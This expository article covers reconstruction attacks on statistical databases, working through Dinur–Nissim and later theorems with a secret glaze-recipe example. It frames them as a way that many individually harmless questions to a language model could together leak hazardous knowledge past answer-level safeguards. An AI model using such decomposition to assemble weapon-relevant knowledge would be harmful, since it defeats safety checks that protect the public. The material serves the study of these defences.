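# Reconstruction attacks and what accurate answers reveal about hazardous knowledge

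## The problem: harmless questions about a harmful subject

A reconstruction attack recovers most of a protected secret from the answers to many questions, even though no single answer reveals it. Computer scientists first studied such attacks on databases of personal records. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that if a database answers many questions too accurately, an outsider can rebuild almost all of its protected contents.

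Language models now raise a similar worry. A model that people consult about virology or chemistry has to answer many questions accurately for students, doctors and researchers. Both subjects are dual-use domains, fields in which the same knowledge serves both harmless and harmful ends. Each contains some hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a weapon. Nearly all the questions are benign queries, which anyone would judge harmless when looking at one alone, but the same person can ask many of them.

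*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a paper on what supposedly safe answers reveal, attributes the problem to the nature of knowledge, which it describes as "compositional, interdependent, and dual-use". It argues that existing work focuses too narrowly on whether a user can get a model to produce a forbidden answer, because a model that never does so may still supply the pieces from which a user can infer that answer. It adds that any proper defence will make the model less useful to benign users. Its central claim is that blocking certain answers does not *guarantee* safety, which is much weaker than claiming that an adversary will succeed. Dinur and Nissim proved a claim of the stronger kind about databases, and it matters a good deal whether their result also applies to language models.

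*Data Protection's Composition Problem*, an opinion article on privacy law, retells a puzzle that shows how little each piece of information needs to contain. A father tells a census taker that the product of his three daughters' ages is 36 and the sum is 13, then excuses himself because he has to take his oldest daughter to her piano lesson. Eight combinations of whole-number ages multiply to 36, but only two of them add up to 13: 1, 6 and 6, or 2, 2 and 9. The remark about the piano lesson shows that the ages are 2, 2 and 9, because only that combination has a single oldest child. Someone vetting the father's remarks one at a time would probably have allowed that one.

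### A secret glaze

Imagine a pottery famous for a glaze whose recipe is a trade secret. Every potter knows the same list of 100 possible additives and firing steps, and the recipe is fixed by which of them the glaze uses. Those 100 yes/no choices are the secret bits, the *n* yes/no values that an adversary tries to recover, and here *n* is 100. They allow 2¹⁰⁰ different recipes, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for a rival to try them all.

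An expert knows the recipe for a pottery's glaze. The pottery lets her discuss the glaze in general terms with students, hobbyists and museum restorers, as long as she never tells anyone whether the glaze contains a particular ingredient.

Her position resembles that of someone who keeps a statistical database and answers questions about groups of records while protecting the individual entries. Each question is called a query. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe a simple form of query in which the questioner picks a set *S* of entries and asks how many of them are "yes". If *d*ᵢ is 1 when item *i* is in the glaze and 0 when it is not, the true answer *A*(*S*) is the sum of the *d*ᵢ over the items in *S*. The keeper's response, *r*(*S*), may differ from the true answer. The size of the difference, |*A*(*S*) − *r*(*S*)|, is the perturbation,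 also called noise or error. If 34 of items 1 to 60 are in the glaze and the expert says "36", the perturbation is 2.

Few restorers would ask for a count over items 1 to 60, but they might ask "How many metal oxides does it use?", which is also a count. So, loosely, is "Is it a fussy glaze to fire?" Dwork and Roth have the more usual kind of database in mind, with one sensitive bit per person, such as whether each patient carries the sickle cell trait. All 100 bits of the glaze belong to one pottery, but that doesn't change the arithmetic of counting. Whether real hazardous knowledge can be broken into bits like these at all is a harder question.

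Dwork and Roth distinguish a keeper who publishes a batch of statistics once from a keeper who answers questions as they arrive. The expert, like a chatbot, answers questions as they arrive, which helps her questioners because they can choose each question based on the previous answers.

### Three older protections

Database keepers had defences long before 2003. Dinur and Nissim found three in use: restricting the queries, auditing them, and perturbing either the data or the answers. They drew on a survey by Adam and Wortmann (1989), who had classed auditing as a form of restriction, along with rules on how many records a query must cover and how far two queries may overlap. As InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* explains, restriction means refusing some queries and answering the others accurately, while perturbation means answering all of them approximately.

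The first restriction is usually a minimum group size. Suppose the pottery tells its expert to refuse any question about fewer than 50 items. A rival asks how many of items 1 to 60 are in the glaze, and she says 34. He then asks about items 1 to 59, and she says 33. Both questions meet the minimum, but the groups differ only by item 60, so subtracting the answers shows that item 60 is in the glaze.

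The same trick works for every item, not just item 60. The rival can ask about items 1 to 50 together, then about the same fifty plus item 51, the same fifty plus item 52, and so on up to item 100. Subtracting the first answer from each later one gives him one bit. Once he knows items 51 to 100, he can use those as his large group and add items 1 to 50 one at a time. After 101 questions, each about at least 50 items, he has the whole recipe.

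In Dwork and Roth's version, everyone knows that a Mr. X is in a medical database. One question asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and the other asks how many people *not named X* have it. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a chapter of course material on privacy, describes an employer who asks the company's health insurer how many staff have lupus. The answer is 417 for staff who joined before 10 December 2020 and 418 for those who joined before 11 December. If only one person started on the 10th, the employer has learned that person's diagnosis. A rule that hides small counts, such as those under five, would not have helped. The employer also didn't need to be cunning, because a system that reports a running total would routinely produce both numbers.

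An obvious repair is to forbid pairs of questions that overlap too much. This blocks the simple subtraction but not its slightly longer relatives. Divide 96 of the items into four blocks of 24, called P, Q, R and T, and let *x* be one of the four items left over. The rival asks for four totals:

- *x* with P and Q
- *x* with R and T
- P with R
- Q with T

He adds the two totals that include *x* and subtracts the other two. Every block cancels, leaving twice *x*, which is 2 if the item is in the glaze and 0 if it isn't. Each question covered 48 or 49 items, and no two questions shared more than 24. A keeper could tighten the overlap rule further, but would then turn away more and more people who only wanted the totals.

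Auditing replaces fixed rules with a log of every question and answer. The keeper refuses the next question if its answer, combined with the log, would expose an entry. Dwork and Roth raise two difficulties. The first is that a refusal can reveal information. Suppose someone asks the expert how many of items 1, 2 and 3 are in the glaze. An answer of 0 or 3 would expose all three bits, so she refuses in those cases and answers in the others. But the questioner can then infer from a refusal that the glaze contains either all three items or none, which cuts eight possibilities to two. She could avoid this by judging the question without looking at the true answer. But any count might be zero, which would expose every item in the group, so she would have to refuse every question.

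The other difficulty is that checking a question against a long history can take an infeasible amount of computation. Ordinary conversation is also a very rich query language, and Dwork and Roth note that if a query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm for deciding whether two questions form a subtraction attack.

The remaining option is perturbation. The keeper can alter the stored data and answer truthfully from the altered copy, or keep the data intact and alter each answer. For example, the expert might round every count to the nearest five. The 34 and the 33 would both become 35, so subtracting one from the other would no longer reveal the difference of one.

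Rounding is poor protection against a patient rival. He asks about item 1, then items 1 and 2, then items 1 to 3, adding one item each time. While the answer stays at 0, the true count is at most 2. When it jumps to 5, the count has just reached 3, so the group before the jump contains exactly two items that are in the glaze. He then adds each later item to that group, one at a time, and the answer is 5 if the item is in the glaze and 0 if it isn't. Once he has confirmed two items this way, he can use them to test the items in the original group. He gets the complete recipe in fewer than 200 questions, even though she rounds every answer.

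Random errors would defeat that method but might not defeat a cleverer one, and a keeper who blocks only known methods can't tell whether the next one will work. Dinur and Nissim asked how much error it takes to stop every method. For about as many questions as there are secret bits, the errors must be on the order of the square root of *n*, or around ten for the glaze.

### The fundamental law of information recovery

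The lesson became known as the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery about a decade later. In the opening chapter of their monograph, Dwork and Roth write that, by this law, "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way". A footnote extends this to every technique for privacy-preserving data analysis, including their own subject, differential privacy (a guarantee that the answers would be almost as likely if any one person's record were changed). They describe the aim of research on differential privacy as postponing the inevitable for as long as possible.

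The law seems to have first appeared in print under that name in the monograph, which has a 2014 copyright date. This is uncertain because Dwork was also giving talks on the subject. Abowd (2016), in *Why Statistical Agencies Need to Take Privacy-loss Budgets Seriously*, credits the name to both the monograph and an undated set of her slides. Future of Privacy Forum's *White House/MIT Big Data Privacy Workshop Recap* records that she made the point about overly accurate estimates at a workshop in March 2014.

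The wording has changed since. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) says the answers "inevitably" destroy privacy, and *Data Protection's Composition Problem* quotes a variant about estimates of too many statistics. These changes are harmless as long as nobody mistakes the sentence for a theorem. It doesn't specify how accurate is too accurate, how many questions are too many, or how much of the secret has to be revealed before privacy counts as destroyed.

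The theorems behind the slogan do give numbers, each for its own set-up. *Differential Privacy and the Right to be Forgotten*, by Dwork, lists nine papers under the law, dated 2003 to 2016. Abowd treats the law as another name for Dinur and Nissim's result, then adds four later papers as extensions. Even Dwork and Roth's few pages proving the law contain more than one theorem. In one, the adversary gets an answer to every possible counting question. In another, the adversary asks far fewer questions, and nearly half of the answers can be arbitrarily wrong.

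The same pages also show that quite small perturbations can protect the secret bits if the number of questions the keeper answers grows more slowly than *n*. "Too many" is therefore a real condition in the law, which does not rule out accurate answers altogether.

### From a slogan to a decision

Anyone judging how accurately a language model may answer harmless questions in a dual-use domain first needs to know whether the theorem applies. It assumes a fixed string of secret bits, questions that add those bits up, and an adversary who can get enough of those questions answered. The glaze example meets these conditions because it was designed to. Laboratory know-how may meet only some of them, in which case the proof doesn't establish whether accurate answers are dangerous or safe.

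The next question is how much the answers leak. This matters even if the theorem doesn't apply, since the father in the puzzle gave away his daughters' ages without anyone adding up secret bits. Answering it requires a measure of how much a set of answers changes an adversary's beliefs, and a way to total that measure over a long conversation or several conversations. The judge can then ask what researchers have measured with language models, as opposed to what is possible in the worst case.

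The question of what to restrict is worth asking only after that. The pottery could have its expert speak more vaguely or refuse more questions. It could also limit how many she answers, choose whom she talks to, or hire an expert who never knew the recipe. Each of these restrictions reduces the help available to the restorer with a cracked bowl, who never wanted the recipe, and the judge has to work out by how much.

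## The Dinur–Nissim theorem and why it holds

Dinur and Nissim proved their result by describing two attacks and showing that both always work. In the first, the adversary asks every possible question, and he succeeds even if each answer is off by a few per cent of *n*. In the second, he asks few enough questions for a computer to handle, but he needs more accurate answers.

### The set-up

As before, the adversary asks for counts over groups of secret bits. The only addition is a limit, *E*, on how far any reply may be from the true count. Bach (2020) points out in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* that the proof assumes nothing else about the errors. The keeper can draw them at random or choose each one to mislead, knowing the whole secret and every question so far. She can also give the same wrong answer whenever the adversary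 repeats a question, so averaging the replies doesn't help.

The adversary aims for blatant non-privacy, which means he can produce a string that matches the secret in all but a vanishing share of its positions. He doesn't have to know which of his bits are wrong. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues instead require nine-tenths of the bits to match, and remark that any other constant close to 1 would do.

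The attack must also work for every possible secret, so it can't rely on some secrets being more plausible than others. A rival potter who knows that green glazes often contain copper could guess that a green glaze contains it without asking anybody. The theorems don't rely on such knowledge, but a real rival would use it in addition to the attack.

### Asking about every group

The adversary asks about all 2ⁿ groups. For every possible string of *n* bits, he works out the count it would give for each group. If any of those counts is more than *E* away from the keeper's reply, he throws the string out. He outputs any one of the strings that are left. There is always at least one, because the true secret's counts are never more than *E* away from the replies.

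Dinur and Nissim's Theorem 2 guarantees that the rival's output is wrong in at most 4*E* places. To see why, let *c* be a surviving candidate recipe for the glaze. Let *I*₁ be the group of items that are in the glaze and *I*₀ the group of items that are not. The rival doesn't know which items are in which group, but he has asked about both groups because he has asked about every possible group.

The true count for *I*₁ is the number of items in it. The expert's reply is within *E* of that number, and the candidate's count is within *E* of her reply, so the candidate's count is within 2*E* of the true count. A candidate can be wrong inside *I*₁ only by leaving out items, and each omission lowers its count by one, so it leaves out at most 2*E* items.

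For *I*₀, the true count is zero, so by the same reasoning the candidate's count is at most 2*E*. Every item in that count is a false inclusion. The omissions and false inclusions together total at most 4*E* mistakes, which completes the proof.

The argument works because mistakes can't cancel inside either of these groups, as they can in most groups. For example, a candidate whose only mistakes are including item 3 and omitting item 7 still gives the right total for any group that contains both.

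With *n* = 100 and *E* = 5, the rival gets at most 20 items wrong, compared with an expected 50 if he flipped coins. Suppose the glaze uses 40 of the items and a candidate omits 11 of them. When the rival asked about exactly those 40, the expert must have said at least 35. The candidate's count is 29, at least 6 below her answer, so he rejects it.

The attacker doesn't need to know *E*. In the version in *What is Aggregate?*, he picks the candidate whose answers have the smallest maximum difference from the replies. The true secret's answers differ from the replies by at most *E*, so the chosen candidate's answers do too, and the rest of the proof still holds.

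*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* also extends the result from bits to whole numbers, such as the grams of each ingredient. The two groups in the proof are then the ingredients whose amounts are too low in the candidate and those whose amounts are too high, and the candidate's errors add up to at most 4*E* grams.

### What 80 correct items are worth

Nobody can improve the bound of 20 mistakes, because an expert can answer in a way that allows all 20. She picks 20 items to hide, ten that are in the glaze and ten decoys that aren't. When someone asks about a group, she counts its other items exactly, then adds half the number of hidden items in the group. Her error is at most 5. It reaches 5 when a group contains all ten hidden ingredients and no decoys, because she adds 5 instead of 10. A candidate recipe that gets all 20 hidden items wrong fits her answers exactly as well as the true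 recipe does.

The theorem gives every bit equal weight, which suits a database with one patient per bit. It suits a recipe less well, because a few items may matter far more than the rest, and an error of 5 could be enough to hide them.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes that Dinur and Nissim's framework doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. In the glaze example, a rival who knows only that he has at most 20 of 100 items wrong has narrowed 10³⁰ possible recipes to about 10²¹, which is still too many to test in a kiln. But a reconstruction this accurate already harms a patient whose diagnosis is one of the 80 correct bits.

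The attack is also too slow to use on a large secret. At a billion questions a second, asking about every group that can be formed from 100 items would take about 40 trillion years. The attack becomes feasible only if the attacker cares about a small part of the secret. Dwork and colleagues note that an attacker can aim a reconstruction at a subset of the records, such as one extended family. If the rival cared about only 20 of the items, he could ask about every group of those 20 in about a million questions. With errors of at most 1, he would get no more than four of them wrong. With errors of at most 5, the theorem would guarantee nothing, since the limit of 4*E* wrong items would be all 20.

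Even so, Dwork and colleagues use the slow attack to show that nobody can safely publish a single "noisy table" from which people can later work out accurate answers to any question they choose. Such a table would contain accurate answers to all 2ⁿ questions, so anyone holding it could run the attack at leisure without asking the keeper anything.

### Asking random questions

The faster attack, from Dinur and Nissim's Theorem 3, has three steps:

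1. Ask about *t* = *n*(log *n*)² random groups. For each group, the adversary flips a coin for every position and includes it on heads.
2. Find numbers *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, whose total over every group is within *E* of the keeper's reply for that group.
3. Round each number to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and output the result.

With natural logarithms, *t* is about 2,100 for the glaze and about 850,000 for a database of 10,000 bits. For comparison, 2 to the power of 10,000 has 3,011 digits.

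Step 2 is a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Each reply adds two inequalities, because the total can be at most *E* above the reply and at most *E* below it. The adversary allows fractions because computers can solve large linear programs quickly, whereas requiring whole bits might force him to search through all 2ⁿ strings again. A solution must exist, because the true bits satisfy every inequality.

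This program suits cases where the keeper's largest error has a known limit. The attack in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) used a later version, which finds the candidate with the smallest total error.

According to Theorem 3, if *E* grows more slowly than √*n*, the adversary can get the share of wrong bits below any fixed level once *n* is large enough. The attack has a small chance of failing because it chooses the groups at random.

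The adversary doesn't design any of these questions to trap the keeper. Bach infers that the theorem also applies in principle to a fixed set of published tables, if the set has enough cells. An adversary may be able to run the attack on answers to other people's questions.

### How a random question rules out a bad candidate

The proof of Theorem 3 relies on the fact that the mistakes in a random group usually don't cancel completely. It can't use *I*₁ and *I*₀, because the adversary will almost certainly never ask about those exact groups.

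Suppose a database has 10,000 bits, *E* = 5, and a candidate makes 1,000 mistakes, half of them false inclusions and half omissions. A random group contains each mistake with probability one half. The gap between the candidate's count and the true count is the number of false inclusions in the group minus the number of omissions. This gap averages zero across groups, with a standard deviation of √1,000 ÷ 2, or about 16.

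The keeper's reply is within 5 of the truth, and a surviving candidate must be within 5 of her reply, so any question with a gap of more than 10 rules the candidate out, whatever she replied. The gap has a standard deviation of 16, so this happens slightly more than half the time.

The adversary's task is hardest when the mistakes are split evenly between the two kinds. If all 1,000 were omissions, the gap would be around 500, and practically any question would rule out the candidate.

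Dinur and Nissim call the general statement the disqualifying lemma. It applies to any candidate that is off by at least 1/3 in more than a fixed share of its positions. If *E* grows more slowly than √*n*, the probability that a random question disqualifies such a candidate stays above a positive constant as *n* grows.

The adversary must rule out every bad candidate, and there may be as many as 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them. Each random question rules out a given bad candidate at least half the time, so the chance that it survives 20,000 independent questions is at most 1 in 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times 1 in 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The adversary can be practically certain that every remaining string is wrong in fewer than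 1,000 places, so any one of them gives him at least 90% of the secret.

This calculation uses only the truth, the candidate and the random groups, not the keeper's replies, so choosing her errors cleverly doesn't help her. Even if she saw all 20,000 questions in advance and planned every error, the bad candidates would still fail.

The proof for the linear program needs one more step, because the union bound can't add up chances over infinitely many fractional candidates. Dinur and Nissim therefore round every number in a candidate to the nearest multiple of 1/*n*. Rounding changes the total for a group by less than 1, so they require a gap of more than 2*E* + 1 instead of 2*E*. This leaves (*n* + 1)ⁿ candidates, which is far more than 2ⁿ. The extra candidates explain the (log *n*)² in the number of questions. With that many questions, the chance that a given bad candidate survives shrinks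 faster than the number of candidates grows.

Any number within 1/3 of the true bit rounds to that bit. The lemma limits how many numbers can be further away, so it also limits how many bits the final rounding can get wrong.

*What is Aggregate?* gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, in which 20*n* random questions leave at most 256*E*² bits wrong. For *n* = 10,000 and *E* = 5, the bound is 6,400 wrong bits, which is worse than guessing. With the same *E*, the bound for a database of a million bits is still 6,400, or less than 1% of the database. According to the chapter, the constants are somewhat arbitrary and a more careful analysis would improve them.

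### The square-root threshold

The square root comes from how random mistakes add up. A candidate with *m* evenly split mistakes has a typical gap of √*m* ÷ 2, and a question rules it out only if the gap is more than 2*E*. The typical gap reaches 2*E* when *m* is about 16*E*². Questions quickly rule out candidates with many more mistakes than that, but rarely those with far fewer. The attack therefore leaves on the order of *E*² wrong bits, which is a vanishing share of *n* only if *E* is small compared with √*n*. If *E* equals √*n*, then 16*E*² is 16*n*, which is more than the total number of bits.

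The attack weakens gradually as the errors grow. For 10,000 bits, the table below shows the chance that one random question rules out a candidate with 1,000 evenly split mistakes, and roughly how many questions the union bound requires. It assumes the adversary can search through whole-bit candidates by brute force.

| Largest error *E* | Chance that one question rules the candidate out | Questions required |
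|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 660,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5 billion | over 30 trillion |

The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the attack becomes impractical well before *E* reaches √*n*. "On the order of √*n*" allows for a constant factor, which matters a great deal when the secret is short. In the glaze example, √*n* is 10. If the expert's errors never exceed 1, about 500 random questions are enough for the rival to get fewer than 20 items wrong. But if the errors can reach 5, a random question is very unlikely to rule out a candidate with 25 or 30 mistakes.

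√*n* matters to statisticians because it is also the scale of sampling error, the chance variation in a count over *n* records. Suppose the 10,000 people in a database are a random sample from a large country where half the population has some trait. The number in the database with the trait would typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. A researcher studying the country already has to accept that error, so she would hardly notice an added error of 5, but errors that small don't protect the people in the database.

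This yardstick doesn't apply to the glaze, because the pottery's recipe isn't a sample from a population of recipes. A restorer who asks about it wants to know about this glaze in particular, so there is no natural threshold below which an error is harmless to her.

### Why no attack can do much better

Dinur and Nissim showed that there is little room for an attack that succeeds against errors larger than √*n*. They described a keeper who is safe with errors of only √*n* times a power of log *n*. Each bit of her secret is an independent coin flip. When someone asks about a group, she replies with half the group's size if the true count is within *E* of it, and with the true count otherwise, so her error never exceeds *E*.

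With 10,000 random bits, the count over the whole database has a standard deviation of 50, and counts over smaller groups vary less. If *E* is 300, she has to give a true count only when it is at least six standard deviations from its expected value, which happens about twice in a billion questions. Over a million questions, the chance that it ever happens is about 1 in 500. Until it does, the adversary could have predicted every reply, so the replies can't help him choose better questions.

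These answers are no use to anyone else. If the pottery's expert gave them, a restorer who asked how many of 30 metal oxides were in the glaze would hear "15" whatever the recipe was. The protection also depends on the secret being random. Suppose the glaze used only 10 of the 100 items and *E* was 30. Half of 100 is 50, which is off by 40, more than *E*, so the expert would have to give the exact count for the whole list.

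The example of this keeper proves that no attack with a manageable number of questions can defeat every keeper whose errors are slightly above √*n*, but it doesn't prove that useful answers with that level of error are safe.

Random sampling allows more useful answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* considers a keeper who answers from a random half of the records and scales up the results. Suppose she flips a coin for each of 10,000 records, deletes the record on tails, and doubles every count. If a group contains 2,500 people with the trait, her answer will typically be off by about 50, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But if the bits are evenly split, no attacker can expect to get more than about three-quarters of them right, however many questions he asks, because she has deleted half of the records. *What is Aggregate?* makes the same argument with a sample one-fifth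 the size of the database, which leaves the attacker with at least 40% of the bits wrong.

Sampling also shows that when the errors are as large as 5% of *n*, even a cleverer adversary generally can't manage with fewer questions than the slow attack. A keeper who answers from a random half can keep her errors below 5% over a number of questions exponential in *n*, so an attack that tolerates such errors must ask at least that many.

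But anyone whose record survived the coin flip is as exposed as before. If the expert answered questions about the glaze this way, asking about one ingredient at a time would produce a 2 for about half of the ingredients, and each of those would certainly be in the recipe. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* therefore warns that preventing reconstruction isn't the same as preserving privacy. An error above √*n* defeats the attack described here, but other attacks still work.

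### What "lower bound" means

Computer scientists call this kind of result a lower bound. The attacks defeat every keeper whose errors stay below a certain size, so a keeper who answers all the questions can avoid defeat only by making larger errors, even with a method nobody has invented yet.

*What is Aggregate?* gives the example of a keeper who will answer every possible question but doesn't want any attacker to get more than 60% of the bits right. Since the slow attack leaves at most 4*E* bits wrong, 4*E* must be at least 40% of *n*, so *E* must be at least 10% of *n*. For the glaze, at least one of the expert's answers must be off by 10 or more, on a scale from 0 to 100.

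The bound concerns only the keeper's worst answer, so her other answers can be accurate. But later attacks work even when a good many answers are wildly wrong, so she can't protect the data by answering a few questions that way and the rest precisely. The bound also applies only if she answers every question the attack requires. Dinur and Nissim showed that smaller errors can be enough to protect the data against an adversary with limited resources.

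Bach says a statistical office can avoid the theorem either by limiting how much it publishes or by leaving its errors unbounded, so that there is no fixed *E*. He adds that Dinur and Nissim's proofs all rely on a strict bound. Unbounded errors therefore fall outside the theorem's wording, but if they are usually small and only rarely huge, they look much like the errors of a keeper who is mostly accurate and occasionally wildly wrong.

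## Later attacks: wrong answers, ordinary questions and real systems

One very wrong answer can stop Dinur and Nissim's faster attack. The attack uses a linear program to find numbers that fit every reply to within *E*, and if one reply is off by 50, there may be no such numbers. A keeper might therefore hope to protect her secret by answering most questions accurately and occasionally lying.

### Occasional lies

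Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) ruled out that defence in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*. Their program picks the candidate with the smallest total error over all the replies, so a candidate no longer has to fit every reply. A lie of 50 adds roughly 50 to the total of almost every candidate, including the true one, so it does little to favour one over another.

The attack recovers nearly all of the secret as long as fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are false, no matter how wrong those answers are. The other answers can also have errors, provided they are small compared with √*n*. The number of questions needed grows only in proportion to *n*.

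The figure of 23.9% comes from working out the best way to lie. Suppose the keeper wants the program to output a decoy string. For each question, she compares the true answer with the answer the decoy would give. She tells the truth when the gap between them is small and gives the decoy's answer when it is large. The true string's total error is the sum of the gaps where she lied, and the decoy's is the sum of the gaps where she told the truth. The decoy therefore has the smaller error, and the program outputs it, if the gaps where she lied add up to more than half of the total. In this attack the gaps follow a bell curve, and the largest 23.9% of them make up half of the total. If she can lie on more than 23.9% of the questions, she can make the program output any string she likes.

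Each question behind this figure asks for a weighted sum of the bits rather than an ordinary count, with each bit's weight drawn at random from a bell curve. Dwork and colleagues also analysed questions in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the answer is the count for a group minus the count for everything outside it. If fewer than 23.9% of the answers are wrong and the rest are exact, the program gets at most a fixed number of bits wrong, however long the secret is. The threshold for getting every bit right is lower, at 22.6% or less. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives the requirement as 75% accurate answers, slightly below the 76.1% in the proof.

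A keeper who tailors false answers less carefully to the questions has to give more of them to prevent reconstruction. Earlier experiments recovered signals when 30% or 35% of the measurements were false, probably because nobody had tailored the errors in this way. The table shows how much the tailoring matters.

| Adversary's method | How the keeper lies | Share of false answers he can overcome |
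|---|---|---|
| Linear program | She knows the secret and every question | Just under 23.9% |
| Linear program | She decides which answers to falsify without looking at the questions | Just under half |
| Linear program | As above, and each error is as likely to be too high as too low | Almost all |
| Exhaustive search | She knows the secret and every question | Just under half |

An expert who is merely forgetful would be closer to the middle rows than to the first.

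The exhaustive search defeats the decoy by counting how many replies each candidate fits. Suppose 60% of the replies are accurate. The adversary outputs any string whose answers come within *E* of at least 60% of all the replies. The true string also fits at least 60%, so the two must both fit at least 20% of the replies. On those shared questions, their answers are within 2*E* of each other. Two strings that differ in many places would almost never agree that closely on a fifth of a long list of random questions, so the adversary's output must be close to the truth.

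He has to search all 2ⁿ strings, though, and the guarantee is weak for short secrets. With *E* = 1 and 60% of the answers accurate, the bound is 1,600 wrong bits, which guarantees nothing about a glaze with only 100 bits.

If exactly half of the answers are accurate, no method is guaranteed to work. Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, describe a keeper who answers half the questions from the true database and half from its opposite, with every bit flipped, so that nobody can tell which half is which. But Dwork and colleagues prove that if a third of the answers are accurate and the secret is long enough, an exhaustive search still narrows the possibilities to at most three candidates, one of which is nearly right. An adversary who can test candidates, as a potter can in a kiln, is not much worse off with three than with one.

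All of these attacks recover the secret in bulk. An adversary who wants one particular bit can use another attack by Dwork and Yekhanin. If 60% of the answers are off by no more than 13, about 2,000 questions give him that bit with a probability of at least three-quarters, whether the database has a hundred bits or a hundred million. He can repeat the attack to become more certain. This would suit a rival who cares about only a few items in the glaze, but he would have to ask for weighted sums, with whole-number weights of up to about 2,000. An expert who answered only ordinary counts would not give him those.

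A keeper who gives wrong answers most of the time can still fail to provide differential privacy. In *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2022), Haitner, Mazor and colleagues consider an adversary who already knows every bit of a database but one. If the database has 100 million bits, the adversary can usually work out the missing bit when just 3% of the answers are within 1 of the true value.

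### Which sets of questions are enough

The attacks can also succeed against a keeper who is never asked about random groups. They need only a set of questions on which very different secrets give noticeably different answers, and a set can have that property without being random.

Suppose the glaze had four possible items and a rival asked four questions. Each row of the grid below, called a query matrix, represents one question, with a 1 for every item that question covers.

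| Question | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Items 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Items 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find item 1, he adds the last three answers, subtracts the first and halves the result. To find item 2, he adds the first two answers, subtracts the last two and halves the result. Items 3 and 4 work the same way.

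This is a small case of a design by Dwork and Yekhanin, which needs only *n* fixed questions for *n* bits. In larger versions, nearly every answer has a tiny weight in the formula for each bit. The keeper can choose errors that make a few bits come out wrong, but those errors mostly cancel in the formulas for the other bits. Dwork and Yekhanin's proof implies that if each answer is off by at most *E*, at most 36*E*² bits come out wrong. For 16,384 bits and errors of up to 5, the limit is 900 bits, or about 5% of the database.

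Suppose the rival instead asks for running totals: item 1, then items 1 and 2, then items 1 to 3, and so on. With exact answers, he could subtract each total from the next and recover every bit. But if the recipe uses every second item, a candidate that uses only the other items is wrong about every item, yet its running totals never differ from the true ones by more than 1. So errors of 1 are enough to hide the recipe, even if the list has a million items.

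The smallest singular value of a query matrix measures this weakness. It is the lowest possible ratio of the distance between two candidate secrets' answers to the distance between the secrets themselves, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012) show that an adversary who asks *m* questions gets at most 4*mE*²/*σ*² bits wrong, where *σ* is the smallest singular value. When errors approach √*n*, this bound guarantees little unless *σ* is on the order of √*m*.

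If he asks one question per item about 10,000 items, √*m* is 100. With running totals, the two opposite recipes differ by 100 and their answers differ by about 71, so *σ* is at most 0.71. When *E* is 1, the bound is therefore at least 80,000 wrong bits, which guarantees nothing because there are only 10,000 bits.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives large discrepancy as an alternative condition. A set of questions has large discrepancy if, however you mark the items plus or minus, at least one question covers many more of one sign than the other. The signs stand for a candidate's false inclusions and omissions, so a large surplus is the gap that exposes a bad candidate. Running totals fail this condition too, because alternating the signs keeps every surplus at 1 or less.

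### Ordinary statistics

In the attacks described so far, the adversary chooses exactly which records a question covers. People who use official statistics usually can't do that, and a restorer with a question about a glaze will ask about properties, such as how many white metal oxides it contains, rather than list item numbers.

Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues found in *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables* that questions about people's properties can be enough for a reconstruction attack. They studied tables that count the people with each combination of a few attributes, a standard format for government statistics. The adversary knows everyone's other attributes and wants one sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis. He can learn how many people in a certain group have the disease from each table that combines the diagnosis with two known attributes. He never names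 anyone, but each combination of attributes picks out a different group.

For 10,000 people, he would need tables for every pair of attributes from a set of somewhat more than 100 known ones, with errors well below 100. The proof assumes that the known attributes are random and independent. Real attributes overlap, and the more they overlap, the less each new table adds. The properties of glaze ingredients would overlap too, since materials of the same type tend to behave alike in a kiln.

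The 2012 paper by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues extends the attack to statistics that don't look like counts. Suppose a hospital publishes a rule for predicting who has a disease from age and postcode, and reports that the rule is wrong for 25 of its 100 patients. An attacker who knows the ages and postcodes can apply the rule and find that it flags 30 patients as ill. Its mistakes are the healthy patients among those 30 and the ill patients among the other 70. For the mistakes to total 25, there must be five more ill patients in the flagged group than in the unflagged group. The attacker has therefore learned a sum of secret bits, weighted +1 for flagged patients and −1 for unflagged ones.

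The same trick works for any published figure that adds up one term per person. A secret bit has only two possible values, so each person's term does too, and the attacker can rewrite the term as a constant plus a multiple of the bit. Linear and logistic regression, which fit a formula to data, also provide such sums, because the best-fitting formula must satisfy equations with one term per person. But the proof for regression needs the number of known attributes to grow in proportion to the number of people, while for tables of pairs, growth roughly as the square root of the number of people is enough.

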